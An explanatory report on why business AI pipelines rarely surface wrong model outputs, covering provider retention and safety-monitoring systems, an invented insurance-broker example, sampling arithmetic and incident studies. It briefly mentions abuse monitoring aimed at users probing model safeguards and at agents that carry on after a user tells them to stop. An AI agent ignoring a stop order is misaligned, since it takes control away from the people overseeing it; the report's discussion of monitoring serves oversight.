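OpenAI, by contrast, said on 19 August that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems analyze related interactions together. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. *Pacing our model development* adds that OpenAI's systems discard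 the data after analysis and retain only these narrow signals. If OpenAI takes action against an account, the customer can investigate using its own records and choose whether to share them in an appeal.

At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI grouped Private Safety Processing with a second system, Private Inference, under the name Private Intelligence. The Chinese news site ifeng described the first as safety review without stored content and the second as optional private processing by the model itself. Private Safety Processing began rolling out in September, and the Russian technology site iXBT reports that Private Inference entered a closed alpha test in November.

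OpenAI's examples of what the safety half looks for are people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop. These all leave a trail across several interactions, whereas a misread invoice is one honest request with one plausible reply. Even if the system did flag the invoice, a category and a severity rating wouldn't let an engineer reproduce the fault. Little public information exists about how well the system does its intended job. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false positives.

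In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, described the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic as a disagreement over who holds the evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. With its November beta, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's approach. Gogia also warned that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it, and that the system is not a forensic record. A customer that doesn't keep its own logs may receive an alert and have no record to investigate.

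Private Inference would go further by hiding prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the model is working on them. It relies on confidential computing, in which the calculation runs inside an isolated part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't look into, and outside parties can verify the controls on access. Apple uses a similar approach when Siri sends a request to the cloud. According to the LessWrong essay, such systems still require trust in the hardware manufacturer and the abuse monitoring, among other things, so their guarantee is weaker than that of end-to-end encryption. If a customer reports an error, an OpenAI reviewer could in principle open the exchange in a standard API log, but under Private Inference the customer would have to supply it.

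The same systems could probably look for mistakes. A scanner with access to stored invoices could add up the lines, compare the sum with the model's total, and send the provider only a count of mismatches. The provider could learn, for example, that a new model version misreads totals twice as often as the last one, without seeing any invoices. It would still need a customer to volunteer an example before it could fix much. However, OpenAI and Anthropic present their systems as protection against misuse and runaway agents, and a general error check would be harder to build because most wrong answers can't be checked by adding up numbers.

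### Buying through a cloud company

Many businesses buy access to AI models from a cloud company rather than from the model's developer. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry (part of Azure) and Google Cloud's Agent Platform offer models from several developers, and a customer can add the service to an existing cloud contract. The request then goes to the cloud company, which adds another organisation to the route.

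Until this year, a model's developer typically saw none of the traffic that went through a cloud reseller. Amazon stated in its 2025 Bedrock documentation that it did not share prompts or answers with the companies whose models it sold. Microsoft gave the same assurance about OpenAI's models on Azure, though it ran its own abuse monitoring. Bedrock did not log prompts and answers until the customer switched logging on, and customers of the other two resellers also had to set it up. A company that accepted the defaults could easily run a payment pipeline for which neither it nor the developer had any record of the model's answers.

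Anthropic's retention rule changed this for its strongest models, because it applies wherever a customer buys them. However, the rule doesn't always mean that Anthropic holds the data:

- On Bedrock and on Google Cloud, the customer must enable retention, and Anthropic says the retained data stays with Amazon or Google.
- On Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service with a confusingly similar description, Anthropic handles the data itself, as it does for direct customers. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)
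- On Microsoft Foundry, retention applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero retention needs a second subscription to use these models. In this case Anthropic gives no assurance that the data stays with the cloud company.

There is some doubt about the first of these. According to a post on Hacker Neus, a copy of a discussion forum, AWS warned in its June launch notice that once a customer opts into retention, its data "will leave AWS’s data and security boundary". That contradicts Anthropic's account, which dates from July at the latest. A forum copy is weak evidence, and the arrangement may have changed between the two statements, but a bank with rules about where its data goes would want its contract to specify whether the data leaves AWS.

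The newer safeguards give the cloud companies a larger role. When a customer uses them through Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the scans and keeps all the data in its own environment, Pogorelec reports. As of late November, Foundry was not yet supported.

This protects privacy better, but a report of an ordinary error now has to pass through another company. A customer who finds the misread total will naturally open a ticket with Amazon, which sends the bill. Amazon can confirm that its service was working, but it can't retrain Claude. The report reaches Anthropic only if Amazon's support staff recognise a fault in the model and pass it on.

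### Models that the customer runs

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, its software configuration determines whether outputs are recorded, and any records belong to the company. This is the most private option available to a business, and some hospitals and law firms choose it for that reason.

One advantage of self-hosting for investigating errors is that the weights don't change unless the operator replaces them. A hospital that discovers a wrong dose in a discharge letter can, if it kept the notes, run them through the same model a year later and see whether it makes the mistake again. An API customer may find that the provider has since updated or retired the model. But even if the hospital confirms a fault, the developer won't hear about it unless someone reports it.

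When a model runs on a phone, the only copy of its answer may be on that phone. The app's maker might collect crash reports, but a silent failure won't appear in them because it doesn't crash the app. Apple, Google and Meta also run private clouds designed to stop the company itself from reading requests, so a harder question can be sent from the phone to the cloud and answered there without the company seeing it.

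The table compares these routes. It describes default or typical settings, and individual contracts can differ.

| Route | Where prompts and answers remain | Who can open them | What reaches the model's developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard API account | With the provider, up to about 30 days | Approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | The full content, though staff rarely open it |
| API with zero retention | Nowhere, unless the customer logs them | The customer, from its own log | Results of automated checks |
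| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer | Category and severity of alerts |
| Anthropic's strongest models, bought directly | With Anthropic, at least 30 days | Approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | The full content, though staff rarely open it |
| The same models with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage, 30 days | The customer | An alert without content |
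| Business chat | With the provider, under standard retention | The employee; approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | The full content, though staff rarely open it |
| Other models through a cloud reseller | With the reseller, if it stores them for abuse monitoring; the customer's own log is off by default | The reseller's reviewers; the customer, if it turned logging on | Typically nothing |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | On the operator's servers, if it logs them | The operator | Nothing |
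| Model on a phone or laptop | On the device, if the app saves them | The user | Nothing, unless the app sends it |

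## What happens to a wrong output inside an automated pipeline

When a firm overpays an invoice, the supplier may notice, but with many wrong outputs nobody is in a position to notice the error. In one invented example, a small British insurance broker receives 2,000 letters a month from insurers about its clients' policies. A clerk used to type the details into a database. Now a program sends each letter to a language model, stores the answer and passes it to other programs.

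One letter announces that the flood excess on a client's home policy, the part of a flood claim that the client pays, will rise from £250 to £2,500 at the next renewal. The letter contains both figures, and the model picks the old one. The error then moves through the pipeline:

1. The model returns a record with a policy number, a renewal date and a flood excess of 250.
2. A validator, a program that checks the format, confirms that every field is there and that the excess is a number.
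3. A second check confirms that the excess lies between £0 and £10,000. If the software also compares the entry with last year's, the two agree, so the wrong figure looks safer than the right one would.
4. The renewal program compares this policy with rival offers, ranks it highly because of its low excess, and renews it.
5. Another program emails the client a summary that gives the excess as £250.

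If the client's cellar floods eight months later, the insurer deducts £2,500 from the payout and the client complains to the broker. If the cellar stays dry, the next renewal letter overwrites the entry, and with it the evidence of the error. Suppose the model makes this kind of mistake in 1 letter in 1,000, or 24 times a year, and 1 client in 100 makes a flood claim each year. A claim would then expose one of these errors about once every four years, and the broker would probably treat it as a one-off.

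### Why no alarm goes off

Companies that run software usually set alarms on its uptime (whether the service responds), how long requests take, and the error rate (the share of requests that fail). None of these measures changes when the model misreads the excess, because the request still completes without an error. The broker's dashboard can show 100% uptime and no failed requests in a month with two wrong entries.

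*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it continues to work as intended. Uptime and error-rate alarms are operational monitoring. Functionality monitoring is harder for the broker because somebody has to establish what the right entry was.

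The validator checks only the form of the answers. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving them a text, a question and a schema, which specifies the fields and data types that the answer must have, and then comparing every value in the answer with a verified one. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, returned a valid record 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right and only 46.9% of its records were entirely right. About half of its records would therefore have passed a validator with at least one mismatch. The best score for values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text extracted from PDF documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

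The broker shouldn't expect error rates this high. The scoring was strict, and a model that wrote "United States" where the reference answer was "American" got no credit. Many questions required combining facts from two passages, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could. The researchers' company also has a model in the ranking, in sixth place. On the other hand, every model received a clean transcript, so the scores leave out mistakes in reading a scan. The gap between valid and correct answers probably does carry over to letters.

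Many providers offer structured-output modes, which constrain the model's answer to the requested format. These prevent many formatting failures but don't remove the need for validation, according to *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), an analysis of 3,997 attempts by nine models. The paper studies a common remedy, in which the software sends a failed answer back with the validator's error message and asks the model to try again. A missing field triggers a retry, but a wrong value in the right format, such as a flood excess of 250, doesn't, and the validation log records a pass.

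The broker could also set an alarm on a database statistic, such as the average excess. Two wrong entries a month, each £2,250 too low, reduce the average over 2,000 letters by only £2.25. If excesses typically vary by about £400 around their average, chance alone moves the monthly average by about £9.

### When the output passes through a model many times

The broker's pipeline uses the model once per letter. Longer pipelines pass the same document through a model repeatedly. One step might split a ledger by category, the next convert its currency, and a third merge it with another file. Each step treats the previous output as correct.

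In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested how errors accumulate in this kind of work. They used editing tasks that can be exactly reversed. In one, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so software can score the result by comparing it with the original, without anyone writing out the correct answers. Each run consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, with no human correction in between. The study covered 19 models and 52 kinds of document, from recipes to crystallography files.

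By the end, the models had lost half of the content on average. The best three had lost about a quarter, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. After the first round trip, the same three had scored between 94% and 97%.

Many round trips were nearly perfect, but a few lost 10 to 30 points or more at once, and these large losses caused about 80% of the total damage. The better models had them less often, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of its runs. A person who checks the document after a good round trip would find little wrong and might stop checking.

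The better models also did damage to documents that is harder to detect automatically. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly corrupted it. A program can catch a missing ledger line by counting the lines, but the count stays the same when an amount is wrong.

Short trials were a poor guide to long runs. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, were almost level after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%. After 20 edits, they were at 48.3% and 64.1%. A customer who chose between them with a quick test would not have seen this difference.

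The exact percentages depend on the set-up. Each score covers both an edit and its reversal, and the models also had to ignore unrelated documents, which lowered the scores. Letting four of the models use tools lowered their final scores by another 6 points on average, though the tools were basic and a specialised product might do better. Companies have since released stronger models, and scores had already risen from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 over 16 months of development. Results also varied by type of document. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models completed all 20 edits essentially without loss. The study gives good reason to doubt a long pipeline that nobody has tested at its full length, but it doesn't show that every long pipeline ruins its documents.

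### Finding the cause

Suppose the cellar does flood and the broker wants to know why the database said £250. There are at least four possible causes:

- The model had everything it needed and chose the wrong figure.
- The prompt asked for "the flood excess" without saying that it meant the excess after renewal.
- The software looked up related documents to help the model, as many pipelines do, and included last year's letter.
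- The code that prepared the letter dropped the second page, which contained the new figure.

All four produce the same entry. To tell them apart, the broker needs the exact text the model received, the retrieved documents, and the versions of the prompt and model in use eight months ago. Few default logs keep all of this for that long.

Rerunning the letter may not reproduce the error, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. If the model gets this letter wrong 1 time in 20, there is about a 60% chance that ten reruns will all be correct. An engineer who sees ten correct answers could reasonably close the case.

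*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a traditional program raises an error at the point where it fails, but the consequences of an agent's bad decision may not become visible until many steps later.

Even with complete records, experts can disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with full inputs, outputs and tool logs. Experts labelled the component responsible for each failure and the step at which the failure became inevitable. They disagreed fairly often at first, with agreement of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

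The researchers then tested automated methods. The default, an agent that searches through the log, named the right component in 65.9% of cases but the right step in only 30.3%. When they withheld the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% for the component and 17% for the step. Both tests gave the method the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, but with complete logs, it found the component in 59.1% of cases and the step in 26.1%. Rerunning the system from suspect steps helped only slightly.

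These agents did longer and more varied jobs than reading letters, so a short pipeline should be easier to diagnose. But the study's best conditions were better than the broker's, since the broker probably has partial logs and no specialist.

Responsibility also depends partly on how it is defined. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. By this rule, if a clerk had reviewed and approved the flood letter, the failure would be the clerk's. The rule is sensible for a firm improving its own process, but it gives the firm no reason to tell the provider that the model confuses old and new figures.

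### How many outputs someone has to check

The obvious remedy is for a person to check a sample. If a share p of outputs is wrong and the errors are scattered at random, the chance that n checked outputs include at least one error is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Each output is right with probability 1 − p, so all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n, and P is the chance that at least one is wrong. For P to reach 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p. The table applies this to the broker and assumes a clerk takes three minutes to compare a letter with its entry.

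| Share of entries that are wrong (p) | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Clerk's time | Equivalent in the broker's letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 hours | 4 to 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 hours | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,498 hours | 15 months |

The number of checks barely depends on how many letters a firm handles. An insurer that processes 2 million letters a month also needs 2,995 checks to find a 1-in-1,000 error. That is 0.15% of its monthly letters and takes one clerk about four weeks. The broker needs the same four weeks of work but is a far smaller business. If typing a letter used to take five minutes, checking every entry would use up 60% of the time the broker saved by automating.

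At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the broker can't reach a 95% chance of seeing an error within a year. Checking all 24,000 letters would give it a 91% chance, because there is a 9% chance that none of them contains an error.

A small firm could more realistically check 50 letters a month, which would take two and a half hours. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the clerk would find the first error after 20 months on average, and by then about 40 errors would have entered the database. It is also easy to read too much into a sample with no errors. If the broker checks 300 letters and finds nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but a rate just under that would still mean nearly 20 wrong entries a month.

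This assumes that the clerk recognises every error. A clerk who looks for £250 in the flood letter will find it, and may well tick the entry as correct. If people miss half of the errors in the entries they check, the 2,995 becomes 5,990.

Repeated errors, such as an invoice layout that the model always misreads, are much easier to find, and the broker can look for them by sampling letters from every insurer. Checking five letters a month from each of its 40 insurers means reading 200 letters, which takes ten hours, and it includes insurers that write rarely, which a random sample of 200 could miss. The flood error depends on a letter's content rather than its sender, so the broker would have to suspect the error before it could choose letters to check for it.

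A second model can do the first round of checking and leave the clerk less to review. Suppose it compares every entry with its letter, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct entries. It would flag about 42 entries a month, one or two of them actually wrong, and the clerk could review them all in about two hours. That would catch far more errors per hour of the clerk's time than random sampling. The main doubt is whether the 80% is realistic, since two models may misread the same ambiguous letter, especially if they come from the same developer. Laban and colleagues also tested general-purpose measures of how similar two documents were, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, and found that they captured at most 25% of the variation in the scores from their purpose-built checkers. Comparing one number with one letter is an easier job, so the broker's second model might do considerably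 better.

### How much companies check, and who does it

Surveys suggest that most companies do some checking. *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 84% of those using AI reported some human input or checking of its output, including 67% that reported significant checking. Only 2% reported none.

These figures are weak evidence about pipelines. The fieldwork ran from February to May 2025, when 85% of the firms using AI used it for language tasks such as text generation and only 7% used agents. An employee who asks for a draft email normally reads it before sending it. The interviewers also spoke to the person in charge of technology, who may not know what happens in each department. A firm that checks only 1 letter in 100 can also truthfully report some checking.

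In a McKinsey survey published in 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its content before use, according to IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*. A similar share said that employees checked 20% or less. Firms in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely to review everything.

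In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report on McKinsey's latest survey, from May and June 2026. The organisations profiting most from AI, about 6% of the sample, were more likely than others to have determined how and when outputs need human validation. Such a rule may exempt most outputs, so we can't tell from this how much people read. One in five organisations in the survey was limiting its use of AI because of running costs. These organisations seem less likely to pay for a second model to check the first.

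The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in pilot or production use. Of those who answered the question on evaluation, 74% relied on people to verify outputs and 52% used a model as judge, with many doing both. Among their agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

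This offers limited reassurance because the figure for human verification rests on only 31 answers. More importantly, 92.5% of the surveyed agents served people, so only about five systems sent their output to other software. The study therefore mostly describes business use where somebody already reads the output, unlike the broker's pipeline. Many simple pipelines that make one model call per document probably wouldn't count as agents.

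Formal testing was less common than human review. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 75% had no benchmark set, a collection of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring after release, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. One team, whose agents helped clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, had no quick way to tell whether the output was right. It learned of mistakes through financial losses or delayed approvals.

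### Barriers that practitioners describe

NIST AI 800-4 has the fullest collection of reasons why firms don't do more checking, despite its usefulness. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It reports participants' comments anonymously and nearly word for word. This method is good at finding obstacles but can't show how many firms face each one.

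Scale is the barrier closest to the broker's problem. Rao and colleagues report that people have trouble keeping up with monitoring when a system gains users or locations quickly. Their participants were unsure how to combine human review with a model acting as judge. Shortages of money and qualified staff also limit monitoring, presumably most at small firms.

Monitoring outputs is also specific to each use. A test for flood excesses doesn't help a firm that summarises leases. One participant said inconsistent metrics across use cases prevented their organisation from building common monitoring tools, and another said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." But every service can measure uptime the same way, which may be one reason firms have alarms for it.

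Firms face further obstacles once they find a problem. Participants described uncertainty about what to do when monitoring turns up an anomaly, and about where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a traditional security flaw. Privacy commitments to enterprise customers can stop companies from sharing information, according to an analysis by Pratt and Tanjaya that Rao and colleagues cite. According to other work they cite, developers don't know how their models are being used unless a deployer monitors that use or passes on information from its customers. In the case of the flood letter, the provider therefore has no way to learn that the model's answer was used in a renewal decision.

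One participant observed that current efforts focus on incidents, which depend heavily on news coverage. An error that leads to one complaint to one broker is unlikely to be recorded that way. NIST's *New Report*, a short summary of the findings, lists how to reduce the burden of monitoring on the end user or customer as an open question.

### Are business customers better testers than the public?

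Business customers are arguably better at catching and reporting wrong outputs than all this suggests. They lose money when an output is wrong, whereas a chat user usually loses a few minutes. They understand their own documents, and they run the same task thousands of times, so they can measure an error rate, which an individual chat user can't do. A large customer also has an account manager at the provider, so its complaint doesn't arrive among thousands of vague reports. The five customers who supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue can presumably get an engineer's attention.

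Better readers and better reporting could make up for the fact that nobody reads most pipeline output. In the earlier invented example of public chat, the provider received one report per 500 wrong outputs. Suppose a business reads only 2% of its outputs, but its experts recognise 80% of the errors they read rather than 20%, and half of those reach the provider rather than 1%. The provider would then receive one report per 125 wrong outputs, four times the public rate. The two rates would be equal if one in eight recognised errors reached the provider.

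A firm that automates a job often has records of people doing it. If the broker kept its old letters, it could run 3,000 of them through the model and compare the answers with what the clerk typed. This would give it a 95% chance of catching an error that the model makes in 1 letter in 1,000. A clerk would only need to look at the mismatches. If clerks made a typing error in 1 letter in 200, there would be about 18 mismatches, 15 of them the clerks' own mistakes. Checking all 18 would take an hour, compared with 150 hours for all 3,000 letters. The broker could repeat the test whenever the provider released a new model, but the public has no comparable test.

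Some businesses work this way. Four of the five teams in the Pan study that built benchmark sets made them from data they already had, such as logs and support tickets. The researchers also found that domain experts made the final check on many agents, which supports the claim that businesses are good at recognising errors. Coding is the strongest example, because compilers and test suites can check a model's work within minutes.

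But those five were out of 20, and the sample leans towards teams willing to discuss a working product. Small brokers are unlikely to test more thoroughly than these teams do. Old records also become less useful, because they contain few examples of new kinds of letter, and once the clerk stops typing, the firm stops adding reliable answers to the set. In insurance work, financial losses don't reveal errors quickly, because they appear only when a claim is made.

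The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that customers report the errors they find. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that they fix errors in their own systems instead. Pan and colleagues found that teams mostly make their systems reliable through design. They rewrite prompts, restrict what the agent can do and add human approval, and some keep an older model running because a newer one breaks their workflow. A broker that discovers the flood error would probably add a sentence to its prompt, such as "if the letter gives two figures, return the one that applies after renewal". This takes ten minutes and solves the broker's problem. Reporting the error takes longer, may require removing a client's details from the letter, and brings the broker no further benefit.

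The case for business customers is therefore convincing for large firms whose outputs a program can check, and for errors those firms can't fix themselves. It is much weaker for small firms with slow feedback. If 500 brokers like this one used the same model, they would store 12,000 wrong flood excesses a year. Flood claims would expose about 120 of these, and few brokers would receive more than one complaint.

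## What providers detect in business traffic

The model's provider handles all 12,000 wrong flood excesses that those 500 brokers store, so it can notice a pattern more easily than any single broker. Whether it does depends on what its systems look for.

Providers have three main ways to find trouble in their traffic. Service alarms go off when requests fail or take too long, and abuse monitoring looks for prohibited use. Anthropic, at least, also has Claude label samples of traffic, as it does for the Economic Index, so staff can study statistics without reading customers' data.

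The first two miss the flood error because the request succeeds and has an honest purpose. A model that read the exchange might notice that the letter gives two figures, but Anthropic's published analyses cover what customers use its models for and how closely people supervise them, not whether the answers are right.

### Service alarms

A monitor is a program that raises an alarm when a service appears to be failing. It either collects measurements such as response times or sends the service a test request at intervals to see whether it answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at Microsoft that raises a serious incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. The broker's model gets 1 letter in 1,000 wrong, so even if this monitor could count those errors as failures, the rate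 of 0.1% would be too low to trigger it.

The study used Microsoft's internal incident database from June 2020, when OpenAI had just released GPT-3, to February 2024. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of incidents connected with generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI, and the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services. They then sorted the serious incidents by symptom, cause and repair, leaving out false alarms and incidents without a detailed root cause. Company policy kept them from publishing actual counts and repair times, so they give times in unspecified units.

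| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that people reported, rather than monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to repair, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The people who reported incidents included Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so customers alone reported fewer than 38.3%. The gap between the two kinds of service remains after removing false alarms. People still reported about 39% of genuine incidents in generative AI services and 14% in other services.

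Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and new services tend to have few alarms. Second, Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service, which don't return fluent but wrong answers. The services should gain alarms as they mature, but better versions of the same monitors would still measure whether requests succeed rather than whether the answers are correct.

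Of the serious incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output. In 10.7% the model gave poor or irrelevant answers, and in 3.8% the content filter let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests. The other serious incidents were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services, which alarms are designed to detect.

The 14.5% is the share of wrong output among serious failures that Microsoft already knew about. An incident entered this sample only if somebody noticed it, rated it as severe and found its cause. The flood error would meet none of these conditions. The figure therefore gives almost no information about failures outside the sample.

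A customer's report also doesn't guarantee that the model gets fixed. In 10% of the serious incidents, the fix came from customers or partners. Microsoft's engineers sometimes advised customers to change their prompts when they judged that incorrect use had caused an unexpected answer. That advice may well have been right in most cases, but changing a prompt is the same local fix the broker would make, and it doesn't change the model.

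The most recent of these incidents dates from February 2024. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) provides newer data, also from Microsoft. It covers all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that serves text, image and speech models. Alarms caught 115 of them, about 74%, before any customer reported them.

Monitoring has probably improved, as the drop from 38.3% to 26% suggests, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier one includes minor incidents and many unfinished products, while the newer one covers only severe incidents on a single platform. The definitions also differ, because the earlier study counted an engineer who noticed a problem as a person.

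In the newer study, Ranganathan and colleagues break down all 156 severe incidents by error code: 115 general server errors, 16 timeouts, and 25 cases in which the service was overloaded, unavailable or waiting for another system. Every severe incident in those three months therefore came with an error message. The platform may have had no bad silent failures in that time, but it seems much more likely that silent failures don't become severe incidents because nothing triggers the incident process. About five of the incidents involved invalid output, but these also had error codes. In one, malformed speech output broke the program that received it, and that program produced the error.

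Providers probably take longer to notice failures that affect small customers. Ranganathan and colleagues found that alarms were slow to catch problems on endpoints (the addresses where a service offers a model) with little traffic, and they recommend adjusting thresholds to traffic so that alarms catch "silent degradations". At ten requests an hour, one failure makes the hourly failure rate 10%, so engineers must choose between frequent false alarms and a looser threshold.

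### Abuse monitoring

Abuse monitoring catches some failures of the model itself, even when the customer is honest. For example, a provider can detect an agent that ignores an order to stop because this behavior resembles an attack. An agent that enters the wrong insurance excess is harder to detect because it appears to be working normally.

Scanning more data, as Anthropic does with its 30-day retention rule, wouldn't change this. A wrong insurance record looks just as ordinary as the thousand correct ones it's compared with.

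### What a model learns from reading traffic

The largest published example of traffic analysis is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. They gave Claude each call with its context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. They used it to assess how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working, whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. Software then grouped similar actions and discarded groups with too few calls or customers, and the researchers studied the remaining groups.

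Claude classified 73% of the tool calls as having a person involved in some way and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

These numbers sound reassuring, and Anthropic describes them that way, but with serious reservations about what its method can observe:

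- It can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so Claude judged each action alone.
- It can't tell whether an action really happened. A stock trade may be part of a simulation, and many of the riskiest calls seem to come from security tests.
- It can't see what the customer does afterwards. A person may review the agent's work in another system.

Each of these could make the actual risk higher or lower than the published figures suggest. Without the full session, a tool call with no person present may belong to a job whose result an employee checks carefully at the end, or it may be the thirtieth in a chain of individually harmless steps that together corrupt a ledger. If an action was only a simulation, the real risk is lower than it looks. But an action can also look reversible when in practice it isn't. Updating the broker's database counts as reversible because a clerk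 could type in the right excess, but the clerk would have to discover the error before the renewal program acts on it.

The estimate that 73% of calls had a person involved is also uncertain in both directions. The true figure would be higher if people reviewed some of the work where Anthropic couldn't see it. But Anthropic checked some of Claude's labels by hand and found that Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none, though it was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved. The text of a customer's email, for example, can look like a user talking to the agent when a program is only sorting the email. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on the involvement visible in the traffic. At least 27% of the calls had no visible person behind them, and it is unknown how many of those a person checked later.

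A person can also be "involved" without reading the output. The same study looked at Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works, but less so for an insurance clerk, who has to open the letter to know that a figure is wrong.

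The sample is also an imperfect guide to business pipelines. The researchers sampled individual tool calls, so a coding agent that edits a file 50 times counts 50 times, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. The broker's pipeline, which sends a letter and gets back a record, may make no tool calls, in which case its traffic couldn't have been in the sample. The method also discards small groups to protect customers' privacy, so unusual uses are likely to be dropped.

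The same method can find wrong answers where people react to them. In the Claude Code data, Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common reason, at 32%, was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. A provider could track that share over time and investigate if it rose. But this works only because programmers typed something into the conversation. The transcript of the flood letter ends with a record that looks correct, and the provider would need to have the letter read a second time to find out that the record is wrong.

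### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of August 2025 are the best-documented case of a provider failing to notice a fault in its own systems. Users complained for weeks, and Anthropic's post-mortem also describes how the bugs affected API traffic.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers for a version the company was preparing, which had a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers sent many more requests there, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

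Complaints also spiked on 29 August, but engineers didn't at first connect them with a change that seemed ordinary. By then there were two more bugs. A faulty setting on Google's AI chips, which Anthropic uses alongside other hardware, occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or write obvious syntax errors in code. The other bug sometimes made the software exclude the most likely next word.

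The third bug is the most worrying for output that nobody reads. When a model writes, it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one of the most likely. Anthropic was using a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results under certain conditions. A fix from December 2024 had been hiding the problem, and engineers removed it in late August because they believed they had solved the underlying fault. A format check would catch Thai characters in a number field, but if the most likely next digit in an invoice total is dropped and the model picks the next most likely, the total is still a valid number.

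The bug was also hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. They rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the pattern. They never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

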